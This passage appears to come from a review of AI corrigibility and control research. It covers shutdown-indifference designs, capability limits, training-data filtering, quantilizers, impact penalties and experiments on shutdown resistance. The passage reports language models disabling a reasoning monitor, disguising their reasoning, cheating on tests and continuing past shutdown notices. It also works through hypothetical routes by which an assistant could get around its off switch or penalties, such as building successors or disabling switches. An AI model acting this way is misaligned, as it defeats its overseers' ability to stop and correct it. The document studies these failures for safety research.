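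The reply adds that copying is the easiest way for an agent to make another one, and the copies would be neutral too. Training a different kind of agent would raise the alignment problem that Salib described. A neutral agent also wouldn't accept worse results to hide its helpers from staff, so staff would probably notice the helpers. This answer is good for an assistant that copies itself to save time, but weaker when the assistant's assigned job is to train a different model, because staff then have to make sure the successor also gets DReST training.

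### Scoring an agent as if it could refuse

Another objection to Thornley's design, from Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), is that it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. An agent that ignores how likely it is to run for any given length of time may plan as seriously for the command failing as for it working. Hudson instead keeps the probabilities and changes what the agent is rewarded for.

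The design can start from almost any goal and has three parts:

1. The agent can refuse any correction at no cost, so it has no reason to pay to prevent one.
2. Its reward for an action is the value it predicts for that action *if it refused all corrections*, even when it accepts them.
3. It gets a small bonus for accepting.

The agent's reward is *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) + δ if it accepts and *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) if it doesn't, where *Q* is the predicted value, under the original goal, of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and δ is the bonus. The agent maximizes only its reward for the current action, which it receives before carrying the action out.

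Suppose finishing a run is worth 10 to the research assistant, shutdown is worth 0, staff will press the switch half the time, and disabling the switch first costs 1. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Work, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the switch, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

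Under the transformed goal, the assistant does best by working normally and accepting shutdown. It never uses the free refusal, but without that option it would disable the switch, because disabling it would have a predicted value of 9 and leaving it alone would have a predicted value of 5.

The design also avoids the coin-toss fault of utility indifference, which valued the agent's work only in cases where nobody pressed the button. Hudson's prediction includes cases where somebody presses the button and the agent refuses, so the agent gains nothing by arranging a press after tails.

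Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid corrections sent through approved channels, and does not reduce its performance until a correction is requested. The result requires that the original goal does not include its own preservation as an end in itself, and that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent has. The agent also accepts interruptions partway through an action. It has no incentive to tamper with its own goal, because it has already received its reward by the time any change takes effect.

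The assistant could still disable the switch as a side effect of its work. As with utility indifference, it would remove the program that listens for the switch if that freed useful processor time. Hudson acknowledges this risk and recommends giving the agent at least a small penalty for disrupting the channels for corrections. Another risk is that the laboratory has to give the agent a working way to refuse. The assistant will use it if training fails to instil the transformed goal and the assistant still simply wants to finish its task.

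Hudson ran two tests on grids. In one, the agent had to pass either a tile that might send an approved shutdown signal or one that might send an unapproved signal, and it could disable either. Hudson wanted it to disable only the unapproved one. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this, while agents trained by four other methods almost never did. In the other test, agents earned rewards for picking both ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a correction that made them pick only ripe fruit from then on. Agents with the transformed goal came closest to the intended behaviour. Agents given a large reward for accepting corrections did nearly as well, but they often ignored ripe fruit beside them to seek a correction.

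Hudson tested three language models on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. Models that knew they could disable the monitor did so 73% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the prompt described the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from about 17% to almost none. The models still cheated in 92% of cases, as the design predicts, because the design makes an agent accept correction without improving its original goal. Hudson described the goal in a prompt and did not train the models on it, so the test shows that models can follow such a description but leaves open whether training would make the goal last.

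Hudson extends the design to successors. The agent can also refuse corrections to the agents it creates, again without penalty, but creating any agent that isn't corrigible brings a penalty larger than anything it could gain. The proof assumes that designers know which actions create incorrigible agents. Hudson suggests that, for now, these could be actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. But the CoinRun agent learned a different goal from the one its training rewarded, so a successor trained on a corrigible goal could still turn out incorrigible. The laboratory would need to recognise such a successor to know when to apply the penalty.

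### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi gives the agent five separate objectives. In order of priority, they are:

1. Wait for approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

An agent with Nayebi's objectives adds up its scores on them, giving safety much more weight than the task. Suppose results on the task range from −10 to 10 with a weight of 1, and waiting for approval has a weight of 100. If waiting scores 1 and acting without approval scores −1, acting without approval loses 200 points relative to waiting, while the task can gain at most 20, so no task is important enough to justify skipping approval. In the off-switch game, a confident agent had no reason to defer to people who make mistakes, but an agent with these weights still waits for their approval.

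The drawback is that the agent proposes every action and waits for someone to answer. If staff must approve each experiment, the delays described in the section on passive systems return, and people under pressure may approve proposals without reading them.

The fourth objective also counts a change to the agent's own objectives as an effect to avoid. This discourages the agent from rewriting its objectives or persuading people to do so, but it may also discourage the agent from reporting a fault in them, because the report would probably lead staff to change them. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would help with such a change.

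Nayebi also bounds the chance that an agent will at some point act without approval, lie or do something irreversible if it has learned its objectives imperfectly. Over *T* rounds, the chance is at most:

ε × *C* × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(*T* − 1))

Here ε measures the errors in the agent's objectives and planning, *C* depends on the gaps between the weights, and γ is how much the next round counts compared with the present one. The theorem requires the safety gaps to be large compared with everything at stake in later rounds, which is possible only if γ is below 0.1. The bound therefore grows more than tenfold with each added round. Even if γ could equal 0.1, the sum for five rounds would be 11,111, so ε × *C* would have to be below about one in a million to keep the bound below 1%. The real chance of failure may be much lower than the bound, but the theorem gives little assurance about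 an assistant that works for days.

The same theorem covers agents that create other agents, but it defines creation so that every new agent inherits the five objectives. That definition is reasonable for exact copies. The theorem does not show that an assistant training a different model would pass the objectives on, or that the new model would learn them.

Nayebi also proves that no method can always tell whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish running. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program. For any program, one can build an agent that disables its off switch if the program finishes and otherwise does nothing. A procedure that could always tell whether such an agent will ever violate corrigibility would therefore solve the halting problem.

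The proof also applies to agents that modify themselves. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe, especially one designed to be simple enough to analyse. Nayebi also shows that checking any agent for a limited number of steps is feasible. Staff could verify the next thousand steps, for example, but the agent could still disable its switch on the step after that. Nayebi calls the framework a guide to what developers should measure, not a ready-made solution for current language models.

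### A single goal

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. The AI does its work because that is how it gets shut down. For example, the laboratory could promise to shut down its assistant as soon as the training code runs ten times as fast. The assistant would then have no reason to protect itself or stay on after finishing.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that reinforcement learning could produce an AI whose goal is to be shut down, and that this goal would act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. If the AI learned to edit its own code, the quickest way to achieve its goal might be to add a line that shuts it down. Staff would then discover from the shutdown that it could rewrite itself.

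Gunter and colleagues observe that an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, because it will shut down instead of doing its tasks. To get work out of it, the laboratory must block every way of shutting down that is easier than doing the work. This would become harder with a more capable assistant, which would find more shortcuts.

The assistant might also threaten people to make them shut it down, which is the objection Soares and colleagues raised against rewarding shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this. An AI that wants to *stay* off, rather than just to be shut down, has a reason to stop people from restarting it, perhaps by damaging the computers they would use. The goal also doesn't cover successors, so an assistant could build a helper that shuts it down and then keeps running.

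Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2024 that corrigibility should be an agent's only goal. Such an agent would do tasks because the people in charge had asked for them, and it would care about those people being able to understand and correct it. If the research assistant found that the program that monitors the off switch was slowing down its work, it would leave the program in place and tell staff. This design has no separate task goal to compete with corrigibility. Other designs do, and each gain in ability may give the agent a new way to pursue the task at the expense of corrigibility.

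Making corrigibility an agent's goal would also help with self-modification, because an agent that judges changes by its present goals would keep that goal and want its successors to be corrigible too. But there is no agreed definition of corrigibility precise enough to train on, and a slightly wrong definition could be dangerous. For example, an agent that wanted staff to *feel* in control would have a reason to deceive them. An agent with no values apart from corrigibility would also provide no protection if the people in charge had bad aims.

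### Would trained corrigibility last?

Yudkowsky and Soares think training is very unlikely to produce lasting corrigibility. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine developers who train a language model not to resist modification and then make it much more intelligent. They grant that the training works at first and that most of the model's other preferences survive. They still expect the trained behaviour to disappear because, like Omohundro, they think almost any other goal gives a system a reason to protect its goals.

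They also draw on their experience with simple mathematical models. If there were a natural design for an AI that lets people fix their mistakes, they would expect a simple version to show up in these models. They held workshops with mathematicians, but nobody found a good one. Without such a design, they argue, developers don't know what they are training for. They compare this to teaching addition from a handful of sums, such as 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16, without knowing the general rule, which makes it hard to choose the right training examples or test whether the learner has understood.

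The workshops are weaker evidence now, because Hudson and Nayebi have since found designs that work in simple models. But both designs assume part of what developers would need to achieve for successors. The argument about goals also applies most directly to a system whose trained corrigibility conflicts with its other goals. It has less force against Harms's proposal, if anyone can carry it out, because that system would have no goals besides corrigibility.

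The main reply is that corrigibility doesn't have to be perfect at the start. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that a sufficiently corrigible system would tend to become more so, because it would help its makers find its remaining faults. Harms makes a similar argument.

Whether this works depends on how fast faults appear and how fast people fix them. Suppose a model fails to be corrigible in 8% of situations. Before training each successor, it helps staff remove half of these faults, and the training then adds new faults in 1% of situations. The failure rate falls to 5%, then 3.5%, and settles at 2%. If the training instead added faults in 5% of situations, the rate would rise towards 10%, even with the same help from each model.

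The reply also assumes that the faults don't affect the system's willingness to help. A corrigible assistant with a poor understanding of which files matter will try to tell staff about the problem. But an assistant that has learned to seek approval instead of correction may hide this, since staff would approve of it less if they knew. Staff would need to find that fault without relying on what the assistant tells them.

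How much capability increases between versions also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a system that becomes far more intelligent than people, while the reply describes many rounds of correction along the way. Staff can test a version of the assistant that is only slightly more capable than the last, and use the previous version to help inspect it. A far more capable successor may find ways around its limits that neither the staff nor the old assistant thought to look for. No experiment has tested whether a system stays corrigible after an increase that large.

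## Limiting abilities, effort and side effects

A laboratory that can't be sure its AI research assistant will accept correction can instead limit what the assistant can do, how hard it pursues a task, or how much else it changes along the way. These limits are attractive because the laboratory doesn't first have to work out exactly what goals the assistant should have.

### Limiting what a system can do

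Bostrom uses the term "capability control" for limits on a system's abilities, as opposed to attempts to shape its goals. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists his four methods, which the table applies to the research assistant.

| Method | In the laboratory | How self-modification could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement, or "boxing" | The assistant runs on machines with no outside connection | Staff take a successor out in order to use it |
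| Incentives | The assistant depends on a reward that staff control | The successor doesn't value that reward |
| Stunting | The assistant gets slower hardware or incomplete training data | The assistant makes its code more efficient or trains on the missing data |
| Tripwires | A monitor shuts the assistant down if it opens the file that lists its permissions | The successor has dangerous abilities that the monitor doesn't test for |

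Confinement makes an AI system less useful. Staff could put the assistant's computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and never read its output, but then they would have no reason to run it. They could instead let it answer only yes or no. Ten such answers can carry only 1,024 different messages, which is enough to choose between experiments but far too few to transmit a program. A successor would therefore stay inside until staff brought it out, which a laboratory that ordered a better assistant will want to do.

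Incentives can influence a system only through its goals. Alfonseca and colleagues note that the system may doubt that people will deliver the promised reward, or that they will recognise when it has done the work.

Slower hardware is a weak limit on an assistant whose job is to speed up code. If the laboratory gives the assistant a tenth of the usual computing power and it makes its own software ten times as efficient, the limit no longer slows it down, even though it has only done what staff asked. The laboratory would have to tighten the limit after each improvement.

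### Removing dangerous material from training

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot deliberately limited the ability of one of its models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to find and exploit software flaws. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it. During development, it had become steadily better at finding and exploiting these flaws. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

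Moonshot then tested the effect on an internal set of tasks that involved exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without removing the material solved 90.5% of them, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the material therefore offset less than 10 of the roughly 57 percentage points that further training had added.

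The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. It was also consistent with Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as reported in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). According to Moonshot, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%.

The effect was probably modest because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. This overlap makes stunting a less promising way to hold back self-improvement. To make an assistant bad at AI research, a laboratory would have to remove material that is hard to separate from ordinary programming and mathematics, which would also make the assistant worse at most of its other work.

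Removal works better for specialised facts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that removes text related to biological weapons before training. The filter used less than 1% of the computation used in training, and it limited the targeted knowledge in models with 6.9 billion parameters about as well as methods applied after training. Developers of biological models also filter training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a DNA model whose training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

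The knowledge can come back if somebody trains the finished model on the missing material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared three defences, with medical knowledge standing in for dangerous knowledge:

- **Unlearning**, which trains a finished model to lose the knowledge. Further training can quickly reverse it.
- **Filtering**, which leaves the material out from the start and is harder to reverse.
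- **Suppression during training**, which filters the material out and also, at intervals, adjusts the parameters to make the model *worse* at predicting text of the unwanted kind.

Suppression was the most durable method. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to bring a suppressed model up to the level of an unfiltered one as to bring up a model that had only been through filtering.

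A self-modifying system is in a similar position to that attacker. If the research assistant can change its parameters and obtain the missing text, it can learn what the laboratory left out. Needing twenty times as much training may deter a person with one rented computer, but it matters less to a system that runs a laboratory's training jobs. The assistant may not need to retrain at all. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the text they were given, for example from a search tool.

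The limit can also disappear without any attempt to remove it. Each successor needs its own training data, so somebody has to apply the filter again. An assistant asked to assemble the best possible data set for its successor might not apply the filter because nobody told it to.

### Whether anyone can check that a system is harmless

Before releasing a confined system, staff would like to know that it will do no harm. Ideally, they would have a program that could check any other program and its input and always report correctly whether running it would harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no such checker can exist, using the same method as Nayebi's proof about corrigibility. For any program *T*, one can write a new program that runs *T* in isolation and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful. A checker that always classified such programs correctly would therefore solve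 the halting problem, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input. A perfect method for containing it would have to handle all of those programs, so they conclude that no such method is possible. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a related theorem that extends the result to every property of what programs do, except properties that all programs have or none do. No procedure could therefore always tell whether a program was superintelligent.

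The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must be right about *every* program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that engineers only need to understand the particular programs they write. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to check. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

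The "busy beaver" problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use to illustrate the difficulty, also shows how much people can do case by case. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before it stops, out of all the very simple programs of a given size. No general method can find it for every size. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of their paper, mentions about 40 programs of one small size that people believed, but had not proved, would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the problem for that size with a computer-checked proof. The problem is still far out of reach for larger sizes.

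Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that approximate checks are possible, though a laboratory could make the error rate as small as it liked but never zero. They are more pessimistic about building only systems that can be checked. Mathematical verification works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change would need to be able to run any program and take in information about the whole world.

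CSER replies that solving hard problems doesn't require running *arbitrary* programs, and that designers could build an AI that never does so. This is a good answer for a system that plans treatments or routes, but it works less well for the research assistant, whose job is to write and run new programs. The laboratory could stop every program after an hour, which would guarantee that they all finish. The theorem would then no longer apply, but working out what a program does in that hour might still be impractically slow or difficult.

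*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building systems only from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always finishes. Its inputs also have a maximum length, so staff could in principle test every one. This is impractical because even a 300-bit input, about 38 characters, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

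Their more practical design adds a judge, a separate program that inspects each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. If the judge always finishes running, no output it would reject can get through, whatever the network has learned. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part. To approve a new piece of training code, for instance, it would need a rule to distinguish safe code from unsafe.

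Self-modification makes the theorem more relevant, because a system allowed to rewrite itself without restriction could turn into almost any program. Checking today's version would then provide little evidence about next month's. Under the design with a judge, the laboratory could let the assistant change its own network freely as long as every output passed through a judge the assistant couldn't edit. The laboratory would have to forbid changes that bypassed the judge, even those that would make the assistant much better at its job.

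### Settling for enough

Another approach, called mild optimisation, leaves a system's abilities alone and limits how hard it tries. The simplest version is satisficing, which means seeking a result that is good enough instead of the best one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong describes an agent that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected number is nine, which meets the target. It doesn't turn the rest of the world into paperclips or keep recounting the ones it has, as an agent might if its goal were to be as certain as possible of having ten.

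A satisficing research assistant that aims to make the code three times as fast would accept the cautious edit from earlier examples, which is certain to meet that target. Disabling the off switch to protect a riskier rewrite would not make it any more likely to succeed.

Armstrong objects that a self-improving satisficer can easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser. An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score will on average score at least as well as one that sometimes settles for less. So if a satisficer could meet the target, a maximiser with the same options could too. Suppose the assistant's target is a fourfold speedup. It could make forty small edits, or it could start a copy of itself with the instruction "make this code as fast as possible" and an expected speedup of ten. Both plans meet the target, but the second only requires writing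 one line of text.

The title of Armstrong's post overstates the case, since a satisficer is indifferent between becoming a maximiser and any other adequate plan. Its choice depends on how it breaks ties. If it takes the first adequate plan it finds, or the one that needs the least work, it may well build a maximiser. Even a satisficer that never changes itself can do this, and the maximiser may keep running after the satisficer has reached its target and stopped.

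Later designs rule out overshooting as well. *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* describes agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity *equal* to a target. If the target is a fourfold speedup, the assistant could choose at random between the cautious edit, with a speedup of 3, and the full rewrite, with a speedup of 4.6. Picking the rewrite 62.5% of the time gives 0.375 × 3 + 0.625 × 4.6 = 4. Always starting a maximiser with an expected speedup of 10 would miss the target, but the assistant could start it one time in three and otherwise leave the code alone, which gives 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 1 = 4. A target for the average therefore doesn't exclude extreme plans, and the design needs another rule for choosing among the plans that meet it.

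### Choosing at random from ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the current name of Yudkowsky's group, proposed a more precise limit. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she was concerned with goals that leave out something people care about. For instance, an AI told only to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

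Her alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as the edits that human engineers make to training code, with a record of how common each one is. It then works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Keep the best fraction *q* of them, counting common actions more heavily than rare ones.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to how common it is.

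Suppose the record contains 10,000 edits, and the highest-scoring one deletes the program's correctness checks, which makes the code fast but worthless. A maximiser always picks that edit. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring edits, so it picks the bad one 1% of the time.

More generally, the quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in ordinary behaviour. The actions it keeps had a total probability of *q*, so each probability is divided by *q* to bring the total to 1. With *q* = 0.01, an action that ordinarily occurs once in a million times occurs at most once in ten thousand. The quantilizer's actions also do at most 100 times as much harm, on average, as ordinary actions.

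If few of the possible actions are harmful, choosing among them at random makes harm unlikely, even when nobody knows which ones are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick will probably miss the rotten apple, but choosing the "best" apple by a flawed standard could select it every time.

*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted collection of actions would come from, since the protection depends entirely on that collection. The agent described earlier could settle in any of four final states, one of which was shutdown. If its collection contains all four equally often and its rewards are random, it chooses shutdown on average a quarter of the time, whatever *q* is. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore analyses quantilizers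 alongside maximisers. But if the collection instead records people who accept being told to stop in 99.9% of cases, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 refuses at most 10% of the time.

Small risks also add up. An action with a probability of one in ten thousand per decision has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in ten thousand decisions. For the human engineers, whose probability is one in a million per decision, the chance over the same number of decisions is about 1%. A system that makes decisions much faster than people will also reach ten thousand sooner.

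Quantilizing gives some protection against dangerous self-modification. If people almost never delete an approval rule, the assistant will rarely delete one. But quantilizing gives less protection against building a maximiser, because AI engineers regularly train systems to score as high as possible. This is an ordinary action in a record of their work, and it may rank near the top.

The bound can also weaken with each generation. Suppose the laboratory trains each successor to quantilize over the previous version's actions instead of people's. The first version can make a one-in-a-million action 100 times as likely, the second 10,000 times and the third a million times, so the bound then allows the action every time. To preserve the bound, the laboratory must keep using the original human record, even though that record will contain fewer and fewer examples of the work the system does.

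The other drawback is lower performance. A quantilizer does roughly as well as the best 1% of the behaviour it starts from. One based on skilled human researchers would be very unlikely to match Claude Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup of Anthropic's test code. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that limiting optimisation in this way would restrict all of an agent's planning and probably wouldn't be worth the loss.

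That paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent learns to plan. In this training, only what happens within a short horizon affects the agent's parameters, and a supervisor's approval replaces later results. For example, a model might write tests for a program and then the program itself. If its reward depends on the final result, it can learn to write weak tests that its program will easily pass. Weak tests bring no reward when each step earns only the supervisor's approval at the time.

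This would remove the research assistant's usual reward for improving itself. If it spent a day editing its own scaffold to save a month later, it would get credit only if the supervisor approved of the edit. Whether training encourages self-modification would then depend on the judgement of the supervisor, who may approve every edit if they want faster progress.

### Penalising side effects

An impact measure penalizes a system for changing the world, or its own power over the world, more than its task requires. It is hard to define "changing the world" so that the penalty applies to deleting an archive but not to slightly warming the processor.

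Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, counts lost options. It compares the situation after the agent acts with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. For each possible state of the world, it asks how easily the agent could still get there. The penalty is the average loss:

penalty = average over all states *x* of max(0, *R*(inaction; *x*) − *R*(action; *x*))

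Here *R* is 1 if the state is immediately within reach, less if it takes more steps, and 0 if it is out of reach. Suppose the research assistant needs disk space, and only ten states matter, all immediately within reach if it does nothing. Four of them require old experimental records. If it deletes the records, *R* for these four drops from 1 to 0 and the penalty is 4/10 = 0.4. If it compresses the records so that unpacking them takes one more step, *R* might drop only to 0.9, making the penalty 0.4/10 = 0.04.

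The comparison with inaction matters because a comparison with the moment when the assistant started would also count other people's changes. The assistant would then have a reason to prevent or reverse them.

Because relative reachability counts only losses, it attaches no cost to gaining power. Turner and other co-authors introduced an alternative that does, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Attainable utility preservation gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. It isn't supposed to pursue them. They serve to measure how much each action would change what it *could* achieve. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the formulas:

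PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*₀)|

new reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*)

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *a*₀ is a baseline action, usually doing nothing. *Qᵢ* is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal *i* after a given action. SCALE is usually the sum of the *Q* values after doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

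As an example, suppose the assistant has three auxiliary goals: analysing old records, running tests and training a second model. After doing nothing, it could score 10, 10 and 20 on them, so SCALE is 40. With λ = 5, its options might look like this:

| Action | Ordinary reward | Attainable scores | PENALTY | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful edit | 3 | 10, 11, 19 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Delete old records for disk space | 3.5 | 0, 10, 20 | 10 | 2.25 |
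| Take over another team's servers | 5 | 12, 18, 30 | 20 | 2.5 |

The assistant makes the careful edit. Taking over the servers has the highest ordinary reward but also the largest penalty. It raises all three attainable scores, and the formula penalizes the size of each change, regardless of direction. With λ = 1, taking over the servers would be worth 4.5 and the careful edit 2.95, so the assistant would take over the servers.

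The auxiliary goals don't have to be things people care about. Turner and his co-authors found that even randomly generated goals made agents more careful, because gaining or losing a lot of power affects almost any goal. For the same reason, the penalty can protect the off switch. If staff are about to press it, an assistant that does nothing will soon be unable to score on any auxiliary goal. Disabling the switch would let it keep scoring on all of them, and that large change brings a large penalty.

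### When the side effect is a more capable system

Whether attainable utility preservation penalises self-improvement, as it seems it should, depends on how the laboratory calculates the *Q* values. Suppose the assistant can rewrite its planning software and become twice as good at everything. If *Q* measures what the assistant would achieve with its present software, the scores rise from 10, 10 and 20 to 20, 20 and 40, and the penalty is 5 × 40/40 = 5. But the mathematical theory usually defines *Q* as what the *best possible* choices would achieve. The rewrite makes the assistant better at finding those choices but doesn't change what they would achieve, so the penalty is zero.

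Relative reachability does worse. It does not penalize the gain, and its penalty for destroying something shrinks as the assistant becomes better able to rebuild it. A more capable version could therefore disrupt more of the laboratory's work for the same penalty, even if it never repaired the damage.

Even when the penalty counts the rewrite, it applies only once. If being twice as capable adds 1 to the assistant's reward at every later step, the assistant recovers the 5 points in five steps and comes out ahead from then on. SCALE also grows as the assistant improves. Doubling its total score from 40 to 80 incurs a penalty of λ, and so does doubling it again from 80 to 160, although the second gain is twice as large. Ten doublings would make the scores 1,024 times as high for a total penalty of only 10λ. The laboratory could avoid this by always comparing the assistant with its *first* version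 and never updating SCALE, which would raise the penalty for the same growth to 1,023λ. But then improvements made by staff would add to the penalty too, and an assistant that was far ahead of its first version might have a reason to weaken itself.

The assistant could also avoid most of the penalty by building a successor, a separate system that speeds up the code but doesn't take orders from the assistant. The penalty is small even if the successor is very powerful, because what the assistant itself could achieve on the auxiliary goals barely changes. The designers could count the successor's abilities as the assistant's own, but they would then need a rule for what counts as a successor. That rule would also have to cover helpers built by helpers, which Everitt and colleagues warn could spread like a virus.

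The assistant may also have been *asked* to build a more capable successor. A penalty that properly measured the increase in ability would then stop the assistant from doing its job. Staff would probably lower λ until the work could go ahead, which would also permit other gains in power of the same size. An impact measure is therefore better suited to stopping an assistant from improving itself as a by-product of other work. When improvement is the task, somebody has to decide directly how much to allow, for example by imposing a waiting period between versions.

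Choosing λ is hard even for ordinary tasks, because the penalty has no effect if λ is too low and the assistant does nothing if it is too high. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* presents a method that adjusts λ automatically as the system runs. It uses statistical techniques to set a safety margin based on past errors, and it guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This suits a system that makes many similar decisions and whose mistakes people can see. It is less useful for self-modification, where one bad change could affect every later decision, including how the system sets λ.

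## What AI systems have done when told to stop or stay within limits

The research assistant's behaviour in these examples followed from the numbers assumed for it. Real language models don't come with such numbers, so researchers have told them to stop, or put them in test environments with rules, and counted how often they complied.

### Carrying on past a shutdown notice

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on thirteen language models, with more than 100,000 trials. Thorstad describes it as the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. Each model had a list of maths problems to solve and ran a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a notice told the model that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting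 if it still managed to answer later problems.

The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad is not surprised, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt the task.

When the prompt told the model to allow shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the prompt made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, but fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, an earlier post about the experiment, also reports that clearer wording made resistance rarer but did not always end it.

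A 2% failure rate is high for an off switch. If staff tried to stop such an assistant once a day, it would fail to stop about seven times a year.

The position of the instruction also mattered. Developers usually put standing instructions in a "system prompt" and the current request in a "user prompt". A permanent rule about shutdown would naturally go in the system prompt, but Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was there.

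Thorstad warns against inferring too much from this experiment. It is a single study of a single task, and no model had to choose between shutting down and causing serious harm. When the prompt asked for compliance, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which already had a reputation for unusually high safety risks. Thorstad thinks the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. These are good reasons not to treat the experiment as a forecast of catastrophe, but the results still matter to a laboratory choosing a model and writing its instructions, because both choices made a large difference.

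### Unfinished work or self-preservation

The models may have resisted shutdown to preserve themselves, or because they misunderstood which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the same experiment. They read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before acting and concluded that it was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they told it explicitly that complying with shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting.

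According to Thorstad, two other clarifications also eliminated resistance in the three models the team tested. One was that the models should comply by requesting the next problem as usual. The other was that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them after they had been wiped.

The models' response to the second clarification is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive. A system with such a drive should resist more when told that shutdown is permanent, but these models stopped resisting. Their behaviour is also better evidence than their written reasoning, which may not accurately describe what caused it.

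Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the resistance either, since Grok 4 kept resisting in two-thirds of runs even when the prompt included instructions for what to do if shutdown interfered with the task. The resistance looks more like a strong tendency to finish assigned work, which a sufficiently forceful instruction could override. This is a limited form of the instrumental reasoning discussed earlier, because the system has no reason to avoid being stopped once the task is done.

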